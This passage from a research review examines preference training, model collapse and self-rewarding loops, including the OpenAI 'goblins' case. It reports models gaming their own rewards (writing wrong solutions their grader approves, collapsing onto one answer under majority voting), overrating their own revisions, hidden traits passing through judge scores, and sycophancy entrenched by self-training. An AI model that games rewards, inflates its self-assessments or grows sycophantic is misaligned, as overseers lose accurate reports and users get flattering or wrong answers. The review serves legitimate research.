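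### Traits that pass through scores

A judge might also influence a policy without writing any of its training text. In October 2026, Kim and Choi reported in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a trait can pass from a judge to a student model through scores alone. Small student models wrote lists of invented words or numbers, which never named an animal the judge had been set up to favour. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, prompted or fine-tuned to favour that animal, and it scored each list by the probability it assigned to it. After training the students on these scores with reinforcement learning, the researchers compared each one with a student whose judge favoured a different animal.

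The researchers detected a shift towards the judge's animal in 18 of 46 usable settings. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative odds of the two animals' names by about 7%. The animals named in the students' written answers changed in only two settings, which could be chance. When the researchers scored each list with both judges and trained on the average, the transfer disappeared in the two settings they tested, though the policy moved just as far. The transfer therefore came from the difference between the judges' scores.

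The researchers did not detect transfer in any individual setting when the judge came from another model family, or when it was a larger model from either family. These judges' scores still reflected the animal, but they favoured different lists, which did not move the student in the same direction. The researchers also tested twelve settings with traits such as rudeness and harshness, and detected a shift at some point during training in seven. By the end of training, two of the shifts were in the opposite direction to the judge's trait.

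Kim and Choi detected hidden transfer only when the judge and student matched, which complicates the case for building a reward model from the policy's own starting model. But their reward was the probability that a judge gave to a text, and a reward model trained on preference pairs might behave differently.

In the best-known form of hidden transfer, called subliminal learning, a student model is trained to copy a teacher model's text. A teacher told to love cats writes number sequences, and a student trained on them becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA. Where the effect appeared, it generally rose and then fell as they increased the size of the LoRA correction. It disappeared when they trained all the weights.

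The effect also depended on the surrounding text. In one run, a student model trained from a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt included the same standard instructions as in training. Without those instructions, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

Nief and colleagues studied students that imitate a teacher's text, so their result does not show whether transfer through scores also depends on LoRA. They also cannot explain the strong effects that earlier researchers found when they trained OpenAI's models through its fine-tuning service, because OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains them.

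## What the research on model collapse implies for preference data

The experiments on favouritism and hidden traits mostly cover one or two generations of training. Researchers studying model collapse have examined longer sequences since 2023, but their best-known results concern generators that train on everything an earlier generator wrote. Preference training reuses only the answers that a judge or reward model scores well. This selection changes which answers disappear, and keeping old data protects against the losses it causes much less than against random loss.

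### How rare cases disappear

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gave the standard account of model collapse. A model learns from a dataset and writes a new one of the same size, and the next model learns only from the new one. Suppose one answer in 1,000 cites a source and each dataset holds 1,000 answers. The chance that a new dataset contains no such answer is $0.999^{1000}$, about 37%. If that happens, a model that exactly matches the frequencies in its training data will never cite a source, and neither will its successors. After ten rounds, the citations have disappeared in about 84% of runs.

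In some runs, chance also makes a rare answer more common, so its average share over many runs stays at one in 1,000. But once its share falls to zero, the answer can't return. If the process goes on long enough, only one kind of answer remains, and each kind's chance of being the one left equals its original share.

Refitting also adds errors. A model may be too simple for the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks can put its highest probability between them, where there may be no data. The training procedure can also favour some solutions over others. Shumailov and colleagues treat both kinds of error as secondary to sampling error.

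"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" tested for model collapse in OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, using Wikipedia text. Each model continued passages from the original dataset, and the next model trained on those continuations. Later models predicted real text less well. They wrote more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. When each round's training data included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

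### Replacing old data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the outcome changes if developers keep their old data. They proved for linear regression that the error stays below a fixed limit when developers add each round's output to the existing data instead of replacing that data.

Estimating a single average shows why. With 100 real data points and a standard deviation of 1, the first estimate has an expected squared error of 0.01. If the next model sees only 100 new points drawn around that estimate, it adds another 0.01. Every later round does the same, so the error reaches 1 after 100 rounds. If the new points join the old ones, the second batch makes up half the pool, and its random error moves the estimate only half as far. That adds a quarter of 0.01, the third batch adds a ninth, and the total never exceeds

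$$0.01\left(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots\right) = 0.01\times\frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 0.016.$$

Whether this counts as avoiding collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. Some concern error on real data, others concern distortion of the distribution, such as the loss of rare cases, and one concerns how much a model gains from more data. Two teams disagreed about a graph in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said it was not collapse, since the error had stopped rising.

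Even one theorem can mix two definitions of model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each generation fits a bell curve to the previous one's samples, the spread shrinks to zero and the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the mean drifts, which has nothing to do with rare cases vanishing. In almost every run, the spread shrinks until the mean stops moving, while the average distance grows because of a few runs in which the spread becomes enormous. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for definitions that describe a single run, since developers of large models can afford only one.

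Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can readily avoid the most catastrophic scenarios, but that the threat to rare data is real. Two of them also co-wrote the reply by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent. Schaeffer and colleagues' conclusion is about pretraining on web text, and the argument for keeping old data is weaker once a score determines what enters the dataset.

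### When a score selects the data

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied this kind of selection. They had in mind people who ask an image generator for four pictures and keep one. In each round, the current model produces $K$ candidates $x_1,\dots,x_K$, and a user picks candidate $x_k$ with probability

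$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}.$$

With two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The next model trains only on the winners. If it reproduces them exactly and there are many candidates per choice, the distribution changes from $p_t$ to

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

Each round multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{r}$ and rescales. After $t$ rounds, the starting probability has been multiplied by $e^{tr}$ and rescaled, which gives the ideal policy for reward training with $\beta = 1/t$. Ten rounds of selecting preferred answers and training on them therefore lead to the same distribution as reward training at $\beta = 0.1$, even though the model is never trained on scores or rejected answers.

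The update also determines how fast the reward rises. Averaging $e^r$ over the new distribution gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

For any number of candidates $K$, Ferbach and colleagues prove a gain of at least $\frac{K-1}{K}$ times the variance, divided by $e^{r_*}$, where $r_*$ is the highest score the starting model can reach. The reward keeps rising as long as answers differ in score, but the increases eventually remove those differences. In the limit, only the top-scoring answers remain, in the same proportions to one another as at the start.

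The stock phrase "Great question!" has a score advantage of 0.62 because answers containing it won 65% of otherwise equal comparisons. With that advantage, each round of selection among many candidates multiplies the odds that an answer contains the phrase by about 1.86. The table tracks a phrase that initially appears in 50% of answers, under three ways of building the next dataset.

| Round | Selected output only | Half selected output, half original text | Selected output added to all earlier data |
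|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 65.0% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| 2 | 77.5% | 60.8% | 62.2% |
| 4 | 92.2% | 62.6% | 68.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 63.0% | 75.9% |
| Limit | 100% | 63.0% | 100% |

The last column uses the remedy of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, which here only delays the phrase's rise. Random errors largely cancel in a growing pool because they point in different directions, but selection shifts the data the same way every round, and the original batch becomes an ever smaller part of the total. The phrase would need more than 400 rounds to pass 95%, so the delay may be enough for a developer.

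A constant share of original text stops the rise. If it makes up half of every dataset, no kind of answer can fall below half its original share. Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit on drift only when selected output makes up less than $1/K$ of the data, so their result doesn't cover this example. The 63% comes from solving the update directly for answers with and without the phrase. Original text from the starting model, rather than from people, would also hold the phrase at 63%, whether or not 50% was a good starting share.

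The team tested the theory with a generator of small images in ten classes. When they selected images by a classifier's score for aeroplanes, aeroplanes took over within ten rounds. When they selected by the classifier's confidence, whatever the class, the mix of classes still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When two-thirds of each dataset was real images, the mix stayed roughly even and the average score still rose before levelling off. The confidence score resembles a reward model that never measures length directly but gives higher scores to a kind of answer that happens to be long.

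Selection can also preserve rare answers. When each dataset holds 1,000 answers, one that appears only once will almost certainly disappear eventually without selection. If it has a score advantage of 0.62, its chance of disappearing falls to about one in four, because its expected number of copies grows each round.

### Selection without a judge

Some loops that seem to have no selection may still contain it. Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations. Lowering the sampling temperature has a similar effect. At a temperature of 0.9, a model raises each next-word probability to the power of 1/0.9, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model choosing between two words picks one of them 60% of the time, five rounds of sampling at this temperature and exact imitation would raise that to about 67%, even though nobody had expressed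 a preference for the word.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small Qwen model for five rounds on biographies it had written at that temperature. They measured the gap between how well the model recognised men's and women's occupations. When the model continued the openings of real biographies, the gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4. When it wrote whole biographies from three examples, the gap rose to 18.8, then fell to 13.5. The model also did much worse on a test of general knowledge. The team did not separate the effect of temperature from other causes.

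Ordinary quality measures can miss the early stages of model collapse. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) repeatedly trained GPT-2 on its own text. Over the first two rounds, the model's perplexity on real text improved from 30.9 to 23.0 (lower is better), while the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how widely probability is spread across possible continuations, fell from 3.48 to 2.64. By the tenth round, perplexity had reached 208.

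### When people's preferences conflict

Selecting answers by a single score leads to a single set of winners, even though users disagree about which answers are best. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied a loop with two scores. Each selection uses the first score with probability $q$ and the second otherwise. They assume that the top-rated answers under the two scores form two separate groups and that all other answers lose share every round. If each group's rating under the other score is also low enough, both groups survive without any original data. As the scores move further apart, the first group's share approaches $q$. In that limit, the result is also a weighted Nash bargain, a compromise that maximises the product of both sides' gains after weighting each side by how often its score is used.

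Mild disagreements give less protection. Suppose some readers give the stock phrase an advantage of 0.62 and the rest give it a disadvantage of the same size. The condition that guarantees survival fails here, because even with equal groups it requires an advantage above $\ln 2$, about 0.69. But the update is simple enough to solve directly. With $a = e^{0.62}$, the phrase settles at a share of

$$\frac{q(1+a)-1}{a-1}$$

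whenever this lies between 0 and 1. If the readers who like it make half the selections, it stays at 50%. If they make 60%, it settles at 83%, and at 65% or more it takes over completely. With a much stronger advantage of 3, the 60% majority would get 61%. A minority therefore keeps something close to its fair share only if it feels strongly.

A conventional reward model removes even this protection because it merges everyone's labels into one score. If 60% of the labels came from readers who like the phrase, answers containing it would win 53% of otherwise equal comparisons. That gives the phrase a fitted advantage of only 0.12, but its share of answers still rises toward 100% because the loop uses no other score. Keeping answers both with and without the phrase requires separate scores, each used for some of the selections.

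Falahati and colleagues also ran an experiment close to preference training. In each of 30 rounds, Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote 500 answers to UltraFeedback prompts and was then trained on the selected ones. ArmoRM scored helpfulness, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, scored safety. Selecting for one score alone made the other worse. Alternating between them kept both at competitive levels and preserved more variety: about 60% of word pairs in the output were distinct, compared with 47% to 49% for either score alone. In the team's image experiments, however, nearly all the images ended up in one class, even though a score favoring another class was used for 30% of the selections.

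### When several models train one another

Preference data usually come from many models, some of which learned from one another. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent such a system as a network with a link from each source to every model that trains on its output. Real data and models that never change are stable sources. A model is unstable if no chain of links leads to it from a stable source. For linear regression and a broad class of other statistical models, they prove that every unstable model collapses, as does every model downstream of one, meaning that its error grows without limit relative to the error from training on the same amount of real data.

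Some real data is therefore not enough to prevent collapse. Suppose a model takes 90% of its data from the real world and 10% from an unstable model whose squared error grows by 0.01 each round. A tenth of the unstable model's error carries over, which is a hundredth of its squared error. After 100 rounds, this adds 0.01 to the first model's squared error, as much as estimating an average from 100 real data points would, and the amount keeps growing. In one of the paper's examples, a fixed model teaches four others and none collapse. When the teacher starts learning from one of its students, all five collapse, even though one of them also trains on real data.

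*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) examines how different the models remain when each has its own real data. It proves an upper limit on the variance between the models' average outputs. If every model takes half its data in equal parts from the whole group and reproduces its training mix accurately, this variance is at most a quarter of the variance between their real datasets. If the shared portion rises to 80%, the limit falls to 4%. In tests with four image generators, denser links between the models and more synthetic data generally made them more alike.

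If the generators behind a preference dataset have trained on one another's output, their outputs may differ less than expected for that number of generators. This is an inference, because neither paper includes selection by a score.

### What carries over to reward models

Developers often fine-tune a policy repeatedly on answers that a frozen reward model selects. The theorems of Ferbach and colleagues come closest to this practice. They proved that reward rises and lower-scoring answers are lost when an idealised policy learns its data perfectly. Yi and colleagues reached a related conclusion for a fixed verifier.

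Training on preference pairs fits the theorem less closely. The formula for the ideal policy is the same, but a real policy also learns from rejected answers and may produce answers unlike any in its data, as Llama did when it learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. The theorem also gives a limit without specifying how many rounds it takes to get close. With a score difference of 0.01, multiplying an answer's odds by 100 would take about 460 rounds, whereas SynPO ran for four.

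The largest gap is that developers often refit the reward model between rounds, while Ferbach et al. and Falahati et al. hold the scores fixed. New labels could slow the loop or speed it up. Suppose readers tire of the stock phrase, so that its advantage falls steadily from 0.62 when half the answers use it to zero when 80% do. If the reward model were refitted on their choices, the phrase would settle at 80% instead of 100%. If the labels instead came from a judge that had learned to prefer whatever the policy writes most, the advantage would grow and the phrase would spread faster than in the table. Both cases are illustrations and don't follow from the theorems.

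A reward model also differs from a generator in that it scores text and doesn't write it. It therefore has no variety of its own to lose, and it fails by ranking answers wrongly or scaling scores badly. The results of Wu and colleagues are closer to this case because they concern regression, which predicts an outcome from given inputs. Wu and colleagues use a family of models as examples that includes logistic regression, and a Bradley–Terry model with fixed features is a form of logistic regression. By analogy, if each reward model labelled pairs for the next by drawing at random from its own predicted probabilities, with no fixed source of labels, its errors should accumulate in the same way.

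Judges usually choose the answer they rate higher, which adds another distortion. Suppose a reward model scores answer A 0.8 above answer B, which implies a 69% chance that a labeller prefers A. Labels drawn with that probability would preserve the gap on average. If the model instead always labels A as better, the next reward model trained on those labels widens the gap as far as its training allows. The ranking stays the same, but the wider gap affects the language model's training in the same way as a lower $\beta$.

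In Wu and colleagues' network, a frozen judge would count as a stable source even if it favoured the wrong answers, because stability here means only that errors stop growing.

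## What happened when models were trained repeatedly on their own judgements

When researchers train a model on its own judgements, it usually improves for a few rounds and then levels off. If training continues, the model can get worse while the scores it gives itself keep rising. Even the experiments closest to a closed loop use some outside information, and in several cases adding a little more reduced or prevented the decline.

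### A model that grades its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B both write answers and grade them. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 worked examples of grading. A model wrote the grades in those examples, and the team kept only the ones that ranked the answers as people had. Each later round had four steps:

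1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer from 0 to 5 three times, and the team averages the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, and the model trains on these pairs with DPO.

The team ran these steps twice, on 3,964 pairs and then on 6,942. The paper counts three rounds because it includes the initial fine-tuning.

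Before the self-graded rounds, the model beat GPT-4 Turbo in 9.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge. Its win rate rose to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The researchers also favoured the later versions when they compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. But the answers became 2.3 times as long on average, and these win rates are not adjusted for length. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

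The model also became a slightly better judge. Its agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rose from 78.7% before the two rounds to 81.7% after them, although the new data included no grading examples. Adding grading examples based on human rankings at the start had produced a much larger gain, from 65.1% to 78.7%.

Claude 2 provided further outside help by comparing versions of the model during training, and the team used these comparisons to decide when to stop. People also wrote the grading instructions. Before the model had seen any grading examples, its agreement with people was 65.1% with instructions that added up points for separate criteria and 26.6% with instructions that described five levels of quality. One criterion awarded a point to answers "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", so the instructions favoured a generator's style.

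### Why the gains shrink

As a model improves, its worst answers start to resemble its best ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues repeated the method for four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025). The gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o mini, shrank ninefold.

The team explains the effect through the gradient of the DPO loss, which for one pair is

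$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards. At the start of each round, the policy is identical to its reference model, so $\hat r$ is zero and the first part equals $-\beta/2$ for every pair. The size of the step then depends on the last bracket. Wang and colleagues prove that this bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the network's internal representations of the two answers. If the answers become almost identical, training has almost no effect.

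Two different answers can also be equally good. The label then becomes unreliable, although the gradient does not vanish. Suppose a judge's error in comparing two answers has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The judge orders a pair correctly 96% of the time if the true gap is 0.9 points, but only 58% of the time if the gap is 0.1. Training on labels for such close pairs changes the model without making it much better.

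Progress slowed but did not stop. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 6.0% to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and finally 19.7%. On Arena-Hard, the score fell from 9.4 to 8.8 in the last round, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

To keep the chosen and rejected answers from becoming too similar, Wang and colleagues added candidates from an earlier and a later version of the model. The original model wrote seven extra answers to each prompt, and the lowest-scoring answer from the original or current model became the rejected one. The team then trained a temporary copy of the current model on these pairs. The copy wrote seven more answers, and the best of them became the chosen answer if the current model scored it above its own best answer. Finally, the team trained the current model on the improved pairs.

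Two rounds of this method reached a win rate of 29.4%, using about as much computation as four ordinary rounds. After correcting for length, the win rate was 27.9%, against 19.9% for the ordinary rounds. Most of the gain came from using the original model's answers, which raised the length-corrected rate to 25.7% without the temporary copy. SynPO also took its rejected answers from the original model.

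Preference leakage could account for part of the measured progress. The judging examples came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the scores, and the team kept only examples on which GPT-4o agreed with those scores. GPT-4o then judged the final benchmarks. Any leakage should affect the comparison between the two methods less than the gain over the starting model, because both methods used the same examples. The gains were smaller on tests with fixed answers. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 53.0% to 56.3%, compared with 55.0% for ordinary self-rewarding.

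Both methods also improved when a better judge, a separate 13-billion-parameter model, replaced the model's own verdicts. A 6-billion-parameter judge did about as well as the model itself.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving*, saw a similar fading with a different signal. Llama 3 8B answered better in English than in other languages, so the team labelled, for example, an English answer translated into Russian as better than one the model wrote in Russian. After one round, when the new model's Russian answers were compared with the old model's, their win rate exceeded their loss rate by 61.5 percentage points. In the second round, the gains in languages other than English were smaller and more similar across languages, which is consistent with the signal weakening as the gap between languages closes.

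### What the theoretical guarantees cover

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor starting model. However, their self-score is not a grade like the one Yuan and colleagues used. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its own answer:

$$r_t(x,y)=\log \pi_t(y\mid x).$$

Putting this score into the formula for the ideal policy, with the current model as the reference, gives

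$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

Each round makes likely answers more likely, whether they are right or wrong. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, then at $\beta=1$ the first answer's share rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. At $\beta=0.1$, it reaches 99% in one round.

The theorem is about this kind of confidence. Let $y_T^*$ be the most probable answer of the final model, after $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs each. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the model gives this answer a probability of at most $1-\delta$ is no more than

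$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\,\right).$$

Here $\kappa_0$ measures how unsure the starting model is. It is the average of 1 divided by the probability of the model's top answer, so it equals 100 if every top answer has a probability of 1%. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any round's model gives its top answer, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $c = 0.01$, each extra round divides the term containing $\kappa_0$ by about 3.3, so the starting model's uncertainty soon has little effect.

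The bound does not refer to human preferences or to whether an answer is correct. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds are not aimed at fitting an outside preference, and they note that published experiments show the same pattern of fast early gains followed by a plateau. But the theorem does not cover experiments in which a model grades answers against written criteria.

Training a model on its own confidence can still improve accuracy. Suppose a model chooses between one right and one wrong answer to each question. On 70% of questions it gives the right answer 60% of the time, and on the rest it gives the wrong answer 60% of the time. A sampled answer is then correct 54% of the time. After enough rounds of sharpening, the model always gives whichever answer it originally gave more often, so it is correct on 70% of questions. More sharpening can't raise accuracy, and the model never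 gives the right answer to the other 30%.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof for majority voting, in which a model samples several answers and earns a reward for giving the most common one. The policy ends up always giving the answer it already assigned the highest probability, even if that answer is wrong.

### Self-scores on problems with known answers

In mathematics, researchers can easily measure the difference between confidence and correctness, because they can check a model's answers against correct ones that aren't used in training. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that matched the majority of the model's own answers to the same question. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote almost random text followed by the same final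 answer to nearly every question, which gets a perfect reward because all the samples agree.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that training collapsed sooner with 16 or more samples per prompt when the reward was based on majority voting or on one of several confidence measures. Training with self-certainty, a reward that measures how far the model's next-word probabilities are from uniform, stayed stable with any number of samples but produced little improvement.

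In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a collapse during mathematics training with confidence-based rewards also lowered scores on programming and general knowledge, while a collapse with majority voting barely changed them. The researchers suggest that the model trained with majority voting had learned to put the same wrong answer in the final box while most of its reasoning stayed intact.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from a model's answers to questions about its own solutions. Accuracy rose and then fell sharply while the reward kept climbing, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve. Supplying correct answers for 1% of the prompts throughout training prevented the collapse.

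The judging instructions can also delay such failures or make them more likely. In *RLSR* (2025), Qwen 2.5 7B solved number puzzles and judged its own solutions. The researchers repeatedly revised the instructions to reduce false approvals, because the average reward the model gave itself could drift away from the verdicts of a checking program.

### Overrating its own revisions

A model's scores can become less accurate even when its weights do not change. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked six language models to translate text into English, then criticise and revise the translation for up to ten rounds. A revision replaced the previous version only if the model gave it a higher score. Scores ran from −25 to 0, and the team defined self-bias as the average amount by which the model's score exceeded the true score.

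One human rater checked 50 Yoruba translations by each of three models. Over ten rounds, self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. The translations showed no measurable improvement. In one example, the source described mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 translated this as healthy rats that had developed diabetes. Two revisions kept the mistake, yet the score GPT-4 gave its translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0.

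Choosing the best of several answers, as in self-rewarding, also increased the bias. Llama 2 7B overrated a single translation by 8.8 points on average, and the best of 32 by 20.9.

Some of this growth would occur even if the judge did not favour itself. Suppose 32 translations are equally good and the judge's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest-scoring one will be overrated by about 6 points on average, or by about 3 if there are only four translations. Accepting only revisions that score higher has the same effect.

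A separate test suggests that models consistently prefer their own wording. Xu and colleagues had three models paraphrase translations from another system. The paraphrases were generally worse than the originals, but the models rated them as better. Translations did improve from round to round when the feedback was accurate and came from a separate scoring model, which could see a reference translation and marked errors without correcting them. Self-bias levelled off after the fifth round in Llama 2 70B but kept growing in the smaller 7B and 13B versions.

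### Tests on newer models

Newer models still amplify some habits when they train on data they have revised or scored themselves. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS-20B. They fine-tuned each model to have a fault, then had it produce new training data from its own answers and trained it on that data once.

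Models that agreed with users' wrong arithmetic usually became more sycophantic. Their rate of sycophancy rose by an average of 7.8 percentage points when they revised their answers and 6.0 points when they scored them. But reward hacking, the exploitation of loopholes in a task, became less common in most runs. The researchers suggest that sycophancy persists because it follows one simple pattern, while models exploit loopholes in many different ways.

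As a control, the team trained models on their own most probable answers without scoring or revising them, and sycophancy fell slightly, by 0.7 points. This suggests that scoring and revision contribute to the increase, though only one method had a statistically significant difference from the control. In this version of self-rewarding, the model scored a single answer instead of choosing between several, so the experiment does not test Yuan and colleagues' full method.

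Sycophancy still increased when an outside reward model, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, selected the answers. Earlier chat training gave more protection. The methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the pretrained Llama models but barely changed it in the chat versions.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained new models on the previous model's output. When each new model started from the original model and imitated its predecessor, the trait usually persisted or faded, including in some runs of 20 rounds. It grew substantially in only 12 of the 270 runs that used free-form documents, and changing the random seed often made that growth disappear.

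Preference training had a different effect. In the DPO runs, the chosen answer always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original, as if users preferred every new release. When each round continued from the latest model, the trait grew across a wide range of settings. The answers mostly stayed coherent, although in some runs the sentences became much shorter.

Restarting each round from the original model mostly stopped this growth. If one round of training triples the odds of a trait, four rounds that build on one another multiply the odds by 81, while a fourth round that starts from the original model only triples them. Roe and colleagues used small datasets and had GPT-4o mini score answers to 12 questions per trait. No judge compared the answers in the training pairs, so the experiment shows what a constant preference for the latest model does, but not whether a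 real judge would have that preference.

### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also retrain the reward model between rounds. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025), a policy learned to exploit a frozen reward model. Retraining the reward model, on either self-generated or real data, greatly reduced the exploitation. The gains still levelled off after several rounds, which the researchers attribute to the reward model's limited ability to check answers.

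*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) examined retraining in more detail, with labels from outside the loop. Human labels would have been expensive, so a 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the labels instead, and its score counted as the true reward. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The large model picked the better answer in each pair, a much smaller reward model learned from those choices, and the policy trained on the smaller model's scores.

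The researchers compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

| Decision in each round | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which pairs train the reward model | The newest pairs, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all pairs so far | All pairs so far worked best |
| Which reward model scores the policy | The newest, a combination of all models' scores, or a model with averaged weights | Little difference with the smallest reward models; combining scores helped more with larger ones |
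| Where the policy starts | The original fine-tuned model, the latest policy, or a blend | The original was the most reliable |

Overoptimisation decreased from round to round. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy reached a KL divergence of about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive true reward at that divergence, whichever pairs the reward model had trained on. Most methods improved little after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

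Keeping all pairs gave the fourth reward model 4,000 instead of 1,000, and Wolf and colleagues attribute its advantage to the extra data. But the two options that used only 1,000 pairs also did much better than the first round. Fresh answers from the current policy therefore helped even without more data, as we would expect from the argument for on-policy data.

Policies that continued from the latest version often failed to recover from early mistakes. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies trained from blended starting points improved steadily on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

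The KL penalty was very weak ($\beta = 0.0001$), which made overoptimisation easy. The labels were also unusually good, because the large model's standards stayed the same throughout. The result shows that a small reward model can learn to match a larger one more closely. If the larger model's judgements differ from people's, more rounds would move the policy closer to the wrong standard, as in the theorem about convergence to a verifier.

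### The goblins in ChatGPT

A similar loop occurred in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overly familiar, and OpenAI checked for verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time.

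A larger increase followed with GPT-5.4. This time, the company found the mentions concentrated among users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality.

The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference, but training explained more. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher.

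The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. According to OpenAI, the habit could then reach later models because reinforcement learning made the words more common in the model's output, and the company reused some of that output for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", along with an unusual number of references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

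In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these words.

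The case shows that a quirk in a reward can carry over into a later model. It does not show how much the reused examples contributed, because the faulty reward may also have been active during part of GPT-5.5's training, and OpenAI does not report comparing versions trained with and without those examples. The experiments by Roe and colleagues suggest that imitation alone would usually preserve such a habit without increasing it, but they used far smaller models and datasets.

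OpenAI also does not report retraining a reward model on the affected text. The published evidence therefore shows a loop in which the policy's output was reused as fine-tuning data, but it does not show that the reward became more biased. People noticed the problem before it appeared in any benchmark. A test of correctness would not have detected it, because a goblin in a metaphor does not make an answer wrong.

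### How closed the loops were

The experiments differ in what they took from outside and in who measured the results, so their outcomes are hard to rank.

| Case | What closed the loop | What came from outside | Rounds | Who measured the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
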